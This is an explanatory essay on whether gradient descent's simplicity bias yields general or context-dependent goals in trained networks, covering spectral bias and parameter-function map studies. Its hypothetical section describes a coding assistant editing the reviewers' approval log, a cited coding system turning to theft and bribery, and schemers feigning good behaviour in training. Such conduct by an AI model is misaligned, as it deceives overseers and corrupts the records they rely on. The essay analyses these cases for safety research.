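# Does gradient descent's simplicity bias favour goals that hold in every context over goals tied to particular situations?

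## The question and the terms it needs

Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions, even when many complicated functions would fit the training data equally well. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Some writers on AI safety infer that training may also lead to simple goals. On this view, a trained system would pursue the same goal in every context, because a goal that applies everywhere looks simpler than one with conditions attached. A context here is a recognisable kind of situation, such as casual chat, coding work or a safety test. Critics reply that a goal that changes with the situation may be no harder for a network to encode, or that the network may have no goal at all.

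The answer matters because developers test AI systems where mistakes do little harm, then rely on the results in settings where mistakes could be serious. A laboratory can watch a model answer chat questions or fix bugs on a sealed-off computer, but it cannot give the model real control of a power grid as a test, because the damage might be irreversible. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) discusses the extreme case, in which misaligned systems irreversibly undermine human control over the world. If one goal guides a system everywhere, evidence about that goal from safe situations carries over to dangerous ones, provided the system is not a schemer (one that behaves well in training in order to gain power for a different, later aim). If the goal depends on the context, good conduct in tests may be weak evidence of how the system will behave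 in contexts that lack the tests' features.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network takes in numbers that represent an input, such as a sentence or an image, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies some fixed operations. A large language model has billions of weights.

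Nobody sets the weights by hand. Programmers choose a loss, which is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs miss the wanted ones on a set of training examples. Write θ for all the weights together, f_θ(x) for the output that the network gives on input x with those weights, and y for the wanted output. With n training examples the loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the penalty on one example. Gradient descent lowers this number in small steps. It starts from random weights and works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Each weight then moves a little way downhill:

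θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

with η a small step size. The version in common use, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of tasks. Part of the fine-tuning is often reinforcement learning, where a reward for good outputs replaces the penalty for bad ones. In either case, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe it, the learning algorithm searches through possible weight settings for one that scores well.

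The loss depends only on outputs for the training inputs. If two weight settings, θ₁ and θ₂, give the same output on every training input xᵢ, then L(θ₁) = L(θ₂), however much the two networks differ on other inputs. Hubinger and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent earns reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training, but they can earn different rewards in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors.

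So something other than the data must determine which solution training produces. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, name two such factors, random effects (such as the network's starting weights) and inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure. Gradient descent may be less responsible for this bias than the question implies. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) cites work on untrained networks in which the architecture, the fixed arrangement of the network's computations, is enough to explain it.

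Testing on examples held back from training can reveal the difference only if those examples come from situations where the candidates disagree, and usually they come from the same source as the training set. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this problem in medical imaging, language processing, genomics and other fields, where the same training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out examples but can behave very differently once deployed. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, because an error rate estimated on one domain does not determine performance outside it.

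### A coding assistant in a fourth context

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant in three contexts. In casual chat, people rate its answers. In coding work, it proposes changes to a program, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. In safety tests, it receives harmful requests, and graders reward it for declining them. After training, it does well in all three.

At least two internal aims would account for this. One is to win approval from whoever judges the output, through helpful answers in chat, working code for reviewers, and refusals for safety graders. The other is a set of goals that each apply in one situation: answer the question in chat, make the program do what the request specifies in coding work, and keep to the rules in a safety test. As long as approval goes to exactly the outputs that meet these goals, the two aims produce the same output on every training example.

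Now suppose the assistant runs unattended over a weekend, moving a company's records to a new database, and by an oversight it can also edit the log where reviewers record their approvals. If the assistant has the approval aim, editing the log is a very effective way to achieve it. If it has the switching aim, the cues for coding work (a code repository and a written request) lead it to move the records, and it has no reason to edit the log.

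The example is a milder version of a hypothetical from Shah and colleagues. In their version, a coding system aims to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work. It writes useful code while that is the best way to get clicks, and later turns to theft and bribery.

How widely a goal applies doesn't determine whether it is a good goal. The general aim in this story is the troublesome one, but "do what the user would want" also covers all four contexts and fits the training data, and a switching package could contain something harmful under one of its conditions. A better reward would not necessarily help either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the right one perfectly.

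Adding weekend runs to the training would separate these two aims but not some other pairs. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training data, but they observe that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run. For example, there is no major world war, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. A learned goal might depend on any such feature without anyone noticing.

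Shah and colleagues also trained small agents that show this kind of ambiguity. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact and is then used up. One agent trained only on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. Its training performance was compatible with a range of goals, from preferring shields over apples only while monsters are present to always preferring them. In 200-step episodes, where the monsters are often all destroyed early, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples, though less than an agent that always preferred shields would. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. They designed many of their examples to produce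 such failures, so this one doesn't show how often they happen.

### Three hypotheses about what training produces

Three accounts of how the coding assistant works internally fit its training record. Two of them involve a planner, a part of the system that works out which actions would achieve a given aim. Ngo and colleagues count a system as planning towards a goal if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

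On one account, the assistant has a planner with a *general goal*, a single aim that guides its choices in every context. On the second, the planner has a *conditional goal*, which guides its choices only when certain features of the context are present, so its aims differ between contexts. On the third, the assistant has no planner and is a *set of heuristics*, many learned responses that are each triggered by their own context. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay that disputes the case for expecting schemers, takes the third view and treats talk of an AI's goal as a way of summarising patterns in its behaviour.

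The weekend run separates the three once something goes wrong, for instance when the usual command for moving records fails.

| | Planner, general goal | Planner, conditional goal | Set of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the aim | The same aim everywhere | Features of the context | There is no aim |
| The three training contexts | Approved output | Approved output | Approved output |
| Weekend run | Edits the log if that is the surest way to approval | Moves the records | Goes through the familiar steps for moving records |
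| The usual command fails | Any other route to approval | Another way to move the records | Repeats the command, stalls, or gives some other learned response |

Conditional goals and sets of heuristics are easy to confuse because both make behaviour depend on the situation, but they are different alternatives to a general goal. Someone who argues that networks learn heuristics denies that there is a planner. Someone who argues that a goal can depend on context without adding much complexity accepts the planner and disputes only how widely its goal applies. A reader could find either argument convincing without accepting the other. The practical worries also differ. A planner with a conditional goal can be as resourceful as one with a general goal in the contexts that activate its goal, whereas heuristics are more likely to fail by handling new situations clumsily.

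Behaviour that changes with the context does not by itself show that the goal changes. The approval-seeking assistant is chatty in one context and terse in another because it seeks approval in both. Similarly, in Monster Gridworld, a planner with the fixed aim of collecting apples and avoiding monsters would seek shields only while monsters are present, even though this looks like a conditional goal.

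The word "goal" is also used in two senses. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether a system searches for ways to meet an objective as a fact about its internal structure, which its behaviour alone does not establish. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Shah and colleagues use a behavioural definition, in which a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whatever is going on inside. Most experiments measure goals in the behavioural sense, while the three hypotheses are about structure.

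Real networks may fall somewhere between the three. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) thinks it quite likely that trained systems will be goal-directed in a "messy" way, with values, habits and skills mixed together and no separate part where training could put a new goal.

### Simple functions, simple algorithms, simple goals

"Simple" can describe at least three things here. A *function* is the complete mapping from inputs to outputs. An *algorithm* is the procedure the network runs to turn inputs into outputs, and different algorithms can compute the same function. A *goal* is the outcome a planner uses to rank its options.

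Chess shows how measures of simplicity can disagree. The goal, checkmate, takes one line to state. An algorithm that searches ahead through possible moves takes longer to write down but is still compact. A table listing the best move for every position would be unimaginably large, and shifting a single pawn can change the best move entirely. The function from positions to best moves is therefore fairly simple if measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it, since the search algorithm is enough, but very complicated if measured by how smoothly its output varies with its input.

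Hubinger and colleagues argue that pressure towards short descriptions could produce planners, because an algorithm can have a shorter description than its outputs. The turn-by-turn solution to one long maze has a long description, while a general procedure for solving mazes has a short one. Strong enough pressure might therefore favour the general procedure even if training contained only that one maze. They add that some tasks, such as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), need no planner because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. The maze argument concerns whether training would produce a planner, not whether the planner's aim would be "reach the exit" or "reach the exit in mazes of this sort".

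### Where the main positions lie

Ngo and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias might produce broad goals if a network can represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English". In an endnote, they allow that a system might instead learn a broad goal with narrow exceptions for the few cases where pursuing it was not rewarded, which would make the goal partly conditional. A direct objection to the simplicity argument is that a network which already tells contexts apart could reuse that ability to switch goals with little added complexity.

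*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that "simplicity" is too ambiguous to support such conclusions, and that what researchers know of networks' inductive biases is evidence against scheming. Carlsmith grants that a schemer's goal could be simpler in some sense, but guesses that the extra reasoning a schemer must do substantially outweighs this advantage. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, a network will learn many drives that together produce good behaviour in training but could balance quite differently in a new environment. Shah and colleagues don't predict which goal a network will learn, but hope that a better understanding of inductive biases would make such a prediction possible.

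## Why networks learn smooth, simple patterns first

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones. It is one of the few inductive biases that researchers can derive from a formula and check by experiment.

### Slow waves, fast waves and the decay formula

Much of the variation in a town's temperature over a year comes from two waves, a slow one for the seasons, which completes one cycle, and a fast one for day and night, which completes 365. Almost any curve can be written as a sum of waves like these. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes over the range of the input. Low frequencies give a curve its overall shape, and high frequencies give it fine detail.

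Suppose a network is learning to predict the temperature from the date and time. Each weight affects the output for many inputs, so a gradient step that raises the prediction for one July afternoon also raises it for nearby hours and days. If the early predictions are too low for all of July, every July example pushes them up, and these effects add together. The daily cycle of warm afternoons and cool nights is harder to learn because afternoon examples push the prediction up, night examples a few hours away push it down, and most of the effect cancels out.

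The neural tangent kernel, K, measures this spillover. For two training inputs xᵢ and xⱼ,

K_ij = ∇f_θ(xᵢ) · ∇f_θ(xⱼ)

where ∇f_θ(x) lists how steeply the output on x changes with each weight. If K_ij is large, a step that moves the output on one input moves the output on the other as well. With squared error as the loss, and constant factors folded into the step size η, one gradient step changes the list of errors e on the training examples by about −ηKe. Some patterns of error keep their shape when K multiplies them and change only in size. These patterns are the eigenvectors of K, and the factor by which K scales pattern i is its eigenvalue, λ_i. The error along each pattern therefore shrinks at its own rate:

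e_i(t) ≈ e_i(0) · exp(−ηλ_i t)

where t is the number of training steps. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, set out this derivation, and Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training splits up in this way. The link to frequency comes from the eigenvalues. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are ordinary sine and cosine waves. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated that the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency k shrinks roughly as 1/k², so the time needed to learn it grows as k².

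Suppose λ₁ is 100 times λ₂. When the first error has fallen to 1% of its starting size, exp(−ηλ₁t) = 0.01, so ηλ₁t is about 4.6. Then ηλ₂t is about 0.046, and the second error is still at exp(−0.046), or about 95.5%, of its starting size. It will take 100 times as many steps as the first to reach 1%. Under the 1/k² rule, λ₁ is 100 times λ₂ when the second wave has ten times the frequency of the first.

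The formula is an approximation for very wide networks trained with very small steps, where K hardly changes during training. Basri and colleagues leave open how far such results apply to large practical systems, but their predictions fit some ordinary small networks. They measured how long four networks took to get within 5% error on waves of different frequencies. The time grew as the frequency k raised to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, even in a network with ten hidden layers.

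They also found that the architecture affects which functions are easy to learn. Most networks add a learned constant, called a bias term, to each layer's result. A two-layer network without these constants cannot represent waves with odd frequencies of three or higher, even though a frequency-three wave is smooth. One such network, trained on 51 points from a frequency-three wave, fit every point using only even frequencies but was badly wrong between the points.

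### Experiments on spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named the bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. They trained for 80,000 steps, using all the points at every step to avoid noise from random batches, and averaged the results over ten runs. The network learned the waves in order of frequency, lowest first. In a second version, the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest, so learning the fast waves first would have reduced the loss far more. The order stayed the same, as the decay formula predicts, because a wave's height changes e_i(0) but not λ_i.

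Nudging all the weights of trained networks in random directions degraded the fast waves much more than the slow ones. Fine detail seems to need many weights tuned to work together, which suggests that few weight settings produce it. Experiments with randomly sampled weights can test this directly.

Rahaman and colleagues tested whether the bias also appears with real data by using images of handwritten digits from two classes and adding waves to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise worsened the network's best score against the clean labels, while high-frequency noise hardly affected it. In a related run, the network's error against the clean labels was lowest around the 200th step, then rose as the network fitted the noise.

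Whether a pattern is smooth depends on how the inputs are arranged. In another experiment, the training points lay on a flower-shaped curve in a plane. As the number of petals increased, the network learned the same high-frequency waves more easily. The curve winds in and out, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. With 20 petals, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights both classified points on the curve almost perfectly but gave very different answers elsewhere in the plane, so spectral bias did not determine their behaviour away from the training data.

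Tancik and colleagues trained networks to output a pixel's colour from its coordinates, and the resulting pictures were blurry. When they converted the coordinates into sines and cosines before feeding them in, the same kind of network reproduced sharp detail. A conditional goal that switches between chat and coding work is therefore a rapidly varying function only if the network represents the two contexts as close together.

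*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) also found spectral bias in modern image classifiers. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the larger ImageNet collection. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved accuracy tended to produce functions that were less smooth overall, with higher frequencies, but smoother close to the examples of each class.

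### From the average answer to finer statistics

The smoothest function of all is a constant, which gives the same output whatever the input. The best constant for a given training set is the optimal constant solution:

c* = the value of c that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ)

With squared error, c* is the average of the target outputs. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, c* is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training pictures show cats, the constant solution gives every picture a 70% chance of showing a cat.

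*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks pass close to this solution before they learn to tell inputs apart. The paper proves this for linear networks, which only multiply and add, if they have bias terms and the data are suitably symmetrical. It also reports the same phase in convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

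The data can produce this phase even when a network has no bias terms. Convolutional networks without them still moved towards the average answer when trained on ordinary digit images, which have much in common. The tendency disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues placed each class of digit in its own region of a larger image, so that the classes no longer overlapped. People who spent three days learning which plants belong to which planets also favoured the most common answers early on, although the experiment could not identify the cause in humans.

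After the average answer, networks learn simple statistics of the inputs. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained identical networks on the real photographs of CIFAR-10 and on three artificial copies of the dataset, then tested them all on real photographs. The crudest copy kept only the mean of each class (its average image) and its covariance (how pairs of pixels vary together), and its pictures looked nothing like real objects. The other two came from image-generating networks and were increasingly realistic. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest copy did as well as the one trained on real photographs, so the finer structure of the photographs made no difference to accuracy during that time. The networks trained on the two better copies kept pace for about 1,000 and 2,000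 steps.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They changed pictures of one class just enough to give them the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the new class, where guessing would give 10%. Later in training the figure fell, often to below 10%.

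They also studied Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, using copies saved during training. They tested the models on two kinds of artificial text. In the first, each token (a word or part of a word) appeared at random according to how common it is. In the second, each token depended only on the one before it. The models' predictions on both kinds reached an early best within the first few hundred training steps, sooner on the first kind than on the second. Predictions then got worse until about step 1,000. After that they improved again, probably because the models had become able to infer a passage's statistics from its earlier tokens.

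### Inputs unlike the training data

The constant solution can reappear after training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested trained networks on inputs that differed to varying degrees from the training data, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of objects. As the difference grew, the outputs tended to move towards the optimal constant solution. The pattern held across eight datasets (seven of images and one of text), three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind current language models.

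In Kang and colleagues' explanation, familiar inputs produce internal signals that line up with the directions the weights pass on strongly. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well and shrink from layer to layer. By the final layers, the bias terms account for most of the output, and in the networks they examined, the output from those terms alone was close to the constant solution. Some of the networks also predicted a margin of uncertainty around each value, and that margin grew as the inputs became stranger, so simple shrinkage of the output does not explain the results.

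The fallback behaviour therefore depends on the loss. In one task, a network could name the class of a picture or abstain. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a network trained to predict the reward of each option, the average reward was −3.5 for naming any given class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier had no training examples where abstaining was the right answer, and it almost never abstained, however strange the picture.

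Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to cause a mistake. They also leave tasks with many steps to future work, so the result is weak evidence about planners. An untested situation may also resemble familiar ones. For example, the coding assistant's weekend run looks much like its ordinary coding work, apart from the access to the approval log.

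### What remains after long training

The order in which a network learns patterns is only a limited guide to what it has learned by the end of training. In the decay formula, every error with a positive eigenvalue eventually shrinks towards zero, so given enough steps, the network fits both the slowly and the rapidly varying parts of the training data. A network that learned a broad aim early could also learn exceptions later, if they reduced the loss.

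Some bias toward smoothness remains between the training points. In the wide-network approximation, the fully trained network predicts a new output as a weighted combination of the training answers. The weights depend on the kernel K, so the kernel that set the order of learning also affects how the network fills gaps. Basri and colleagues show a deep network that filled a gap in its data with a slow wave, even though a more direct curve would also have fitted the points.

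Evidence on whether networks keep what they learned early is mixed. When Basri and colleagues randomly changed half the labels in a set of digit images, accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose steeply, then fell as the network memorised the wrong labels. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the models in their study partly forgot the early statistics as more sophisticated features took over, and that larger language models have more room to retain them. But Rubruck and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which networks kept doing well on the examples that an early, nearly linear classifier had got right, even after they began to overfit.

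Longer training can also strengthen simplicity bias. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied small networks on data where the label can be determined only from two features together. They concluded that the networks relied on a narrower set of features late in training, although this part of the proof relies on an assumption about how a four-neuron network converges, which they checked only by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new situations, and their tests on images that pair a digit with a photograph support this.

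Most of these results come from small networks or image classifiers, and all date from 2018 to 2024. The Pythia models are the closest to a modern assistant, but Belrose and colleagues studied them only while they learned to predict text. The order in which they learned word statistics doesn't show which aims fine-tuning would produce first, or which would last.

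## Why most parameter settings give simple functions

Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns patterns during training. Other researchers examined untrained networks and found that random weights produce simple functions far more often than picking functions at random would. If this preference exists before training, it may account for much of the simplicity bias seen in gradient descent.

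### The parameter-function map

The parameter-function map takes each setting θ of a network's weights to the function f_θ that the network computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis used this map to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new inputs.

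Many settings lead to the same function. If two units in a layer swap places and take all their connections with them, the list of weights changes but the output stays the same for every input. Some functions have far more settings than others, so random weights produce them more often. The chance that random weights compute a function f is its prior:

P(f) = Pr(f_θ = f), for random θ ~ P_par

P_par is the distribution the weights are drawn from, usually a bell curve centred on zero. A "prior" is a probability assigned before seeing any data.

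To estimate P(f), researchers can generate many random parameter settings and count how often each function appears. This only works if the same function can appear repeatedly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. With 7 inputs there are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, and a string of 128 digits describes a function fully by listing its output for each combination in order. (With two inputs, the string 0110 describes the function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.) There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

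Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units each, and they drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings. Some functions appeared many times, though a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted Zipf's law, in which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. On that fit, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws, and probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because the rarer functions never appeared in the sample. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the rank-probability curve.

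### A bound from the theory of short programs

The common functions turn out to be the simple ones, and algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can be and still produce a given object, suggests why. The length of the shortest such program is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K. Suppose someone writes a computer program by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l), so an object x with complexity K(x) appears with probability at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs that also produce x raise its chances further. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, limits how much they can add:

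2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c)

The constant c depends on the computer but not on x. Short descriptions therefore make an object exponentially more likely.

A neural network is not a general-purpose computer running random programs, and nobody can compute K exactly. Valle Pérez and colleagues relied on a weaker result from 2018, by Dingle, Camargo and Louis, which applies to many ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. For networks it gives

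P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is a computable stand-in for the true complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on the function. If a = 1, the upper limit for a function of complexity 30 is 2²⁰ (about a million) times higher than for one of complexity 50. With a gap of 40 bits instead of 20, it is about a trillion times higher.

The bound holds only if the map is simple compared with its outputs and many inputs lead to the same output. The theory describes the form a bias will take if there is one, but it does not prove that a given map is biased, which is why the sampling experiments matter.

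The usual stand-in for K is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from the same family of ideas as file compression. An algorithm reads the 128-digit string and adds each new pattern it meets to a dictionary, so a repetitive string needs few entries. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give the formula

K(f) = log₂(128) × (N_forwards + N_backwards) / 2

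where the two N's are the numbers of dictionary entries when the algorithm reads the string in each direction. Since log₂(128) = 7, each extra entry in either direction adds 3.5 to the score. The two constant strings, all zeros and all ones, get a score of 7 by definition. The highest score in their samples was 179, although simply writing out the string takes only 128 bits, so the measure exaggerates complexity at the top of the scale.

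In the experiment by Valle Pérez and colleagues, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Probability also correlated with other measures of simplicity, including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. They found a similar pattern when they used a four-layer convolutional network with random weights to label 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. There, they measured complexity as the share of photographs whose label could be changed by a small alteration to the photograph.

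The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a function with five inputs whose output string is 1001 repeated eight times, which never appeared in 10⁸ random draws. They argue that such exceptions can have only a small total probability, because they come from unusually simple weight settings and nearly all settings are complex.

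### Weakening the bias on purpose

Random weights tend to give simple functions, but this doesn't prove that simplicity bias makes networks generalise well, because some other property could be responsible. A better test would vary the strength of the bias and see whether performance changes with it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), the published version of the 2023 study.

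They used networks whose units apply the tanh function, which squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1, and drew the random weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σ_w. When σ_w is large, small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the chaotic regime. In the 2023 version, they prove that every function is equally likely in the extreme case of infinitely wide and deep networks with unlimited σ_w, so the simplicity bias disappears. But with the more popular ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, the bias hardly changes with σ_w.

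The networks had 10 hidden layers of 40 units. For the untrained networks, Mingard and colleagues drew 10⁸ random weight settings at each of several values of σ_w between 1 and 8, and recorded which function of 7 inputs each setting computed. They then used a variant of SGD to train networks on target functions of varying complexity, starting from 1,000 random points for each target. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. The generalisation error is the share of the 64 test answers that a network gets wrong.

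Training fixes half the answers, which leaves 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) functions that fit the data. A learner that picks one of these at random gets half the test answers wrong on average. Networks with σ_w = 1 did far better than this on simple targets. Networks with σ_w = 8 also fitted every training example, but had significantly higher test error on the same targets. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did poorly on very complex ones.

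The two networks also made different kinds of mistake. At σ_w = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while at σ_w = 8, training typically found functions more complex than it. Both networks used the same training method, so the difference came from the distribution of functions that each started with.

A bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is fairly simple. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods perform equally badly when averaged over every possible target, so a method that does better on simple functions must do slightly worse on others. Mingard and colleagues saw this with parity, the function that outputs whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even. In a five-input version of the experiment with 16 training examples, the σ_w = 1 network did worse on parity than random guessing, but with seven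 inputs and 100 training examples, it learned parity well.

### Why the total probability is nearly flat

The σ_w = 8 network still strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. The network generalises badly because even this preference is too weak.

The reason is that complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, since each extra bit of description doubles the number of things one can describe. To find the chance that random weights give some function of complexity K, one adds up P(f) over all the functions at that level. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias, the total is

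P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

When α = 1, the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity has the same total probability. P(K) was nearly flat for the σ_w = 1 network, as this predicts. Any one simple function was far more likely than any one complex function, but there were so many more complex functions that the total probability at each level was about the same.

The claim that most parameter settings give simple functions is true only in comparison with choosing uniformly at random among the 2¹²⁸ functions, which would almost always give one close to the maximum complexity. Random weights give functions from across the whole range of complexity, and are not especially likely to give one of the very simplest.

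Suppose α is 0.8 instead of 1, and two levels of complexity are 100 bits apart. Each function at the simpler level is 2⁸⁰ times as likely as each one at the more complex level. But the more complex level has 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions, so its total probability is 2²⁰ times higher. Random weights would almost always give functions near the complex end, much as they do in the σ_w = 8 network. Too strong a bias would also be a problem, because the network would have difficulty learning complex functions when the data required them. Mingard and colleagues could not build networks with a much stronger bias than the σ_w = 1 network, so they could not test this.

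In a further experiment, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit and measured the error of the rest, using 100 training examples. The error of a learner that picked at random among the allowed functions grew steadily as the limit rose. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference to the error of the σ_w = 1 network, because the network rarely produced the extra functions this allowed.

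### How data select a level of complexity

Training data rule out every function that gets a training example wrong. Write S for the training set. For a function that fits all of S, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. For every other function, P(f | S) is zero. This is the posterior, the probability after the data have arrived. Dividing by P(S) does not change the ratio between two functions that both fit. If one was a million times as likely as the other before training, it is still a million times as likely afterwards.

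More data still help, because inaccurate functions become less likely to survive. If a function is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, the chance that it fits m random training examples is about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs survives about once in 850 training sets, and one that is wrong on 25% survives about once in 100 million. Grouping the functions by complexity gives

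P(K | S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

where ε_K is the error of the most accurate functions at complexity K. These errors are smallest near the complexity of the target. A much simpler function can't reproduce all of the target's detail, and a much more complex one usually contains detail that the target lacks.

When P(K) is flat, the second factor determines the posterior, which concentrates near the target's complexity, and more tightly as m grows. With σ_w = 8, P(K) rises so steeply that the posterior shifts towards functions more complex than the target. Mingard and colleagues compared these predictions with the functions that trained networks found, for targets of three different complexities and several training set sizes. The formula captured the main trends, even though they estimated ε_K from only the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity. Using one or fifty instead made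 little difference.

They also trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As σ_w or the number of layers grew, the networks generalised worse, and random weights gave more complex functions. This fits the explanation from Boolean functions, but it is weaker evidence, because there are too many possible functions on images to calculate the posterior in the same way.

### Is the bias in gradient descent or in the architecture?

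Random sampling, which means drawing random weights until some setting fits the data, is far too slow for training networks. But comparing it with gradient descent can show how much gradient descent adds to the simplicity bias. If the two methods find the same functions equally often, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights account for the bias.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different starting weights, stopping most runs as soon as the network made no errors on the training data S. They then recorded the labels each copy gave to a set of test examples, and counted copies that gave the same labels as the same function. The share of copies that reached a function f was their estimate of P_SGD(f | S), the chance that gradient descent finds f.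 They also estimated P_B(f | S), the chance that randomly sampled weights produce f, given that they fit S. For this second estimate they used Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks exactly and wide finite networks approximately.

The two probabilities were close for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for several variants of SGD. The tasks all had only two classes, and the data included digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions that fitted the training data, and gradient descent mostly found the few functions with the highest values. Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias, though they found smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and the batch size.

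Later work debated a related idea, the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) credits it to *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang and colleagues, 2022). The hypothesis holds that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that generalise badly. Gradient descent would then find good solutions mainly because there are more of them. Some versions also make a claim about training itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the hypothesis as the idea that, apart from the loss, relative volume is the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces.

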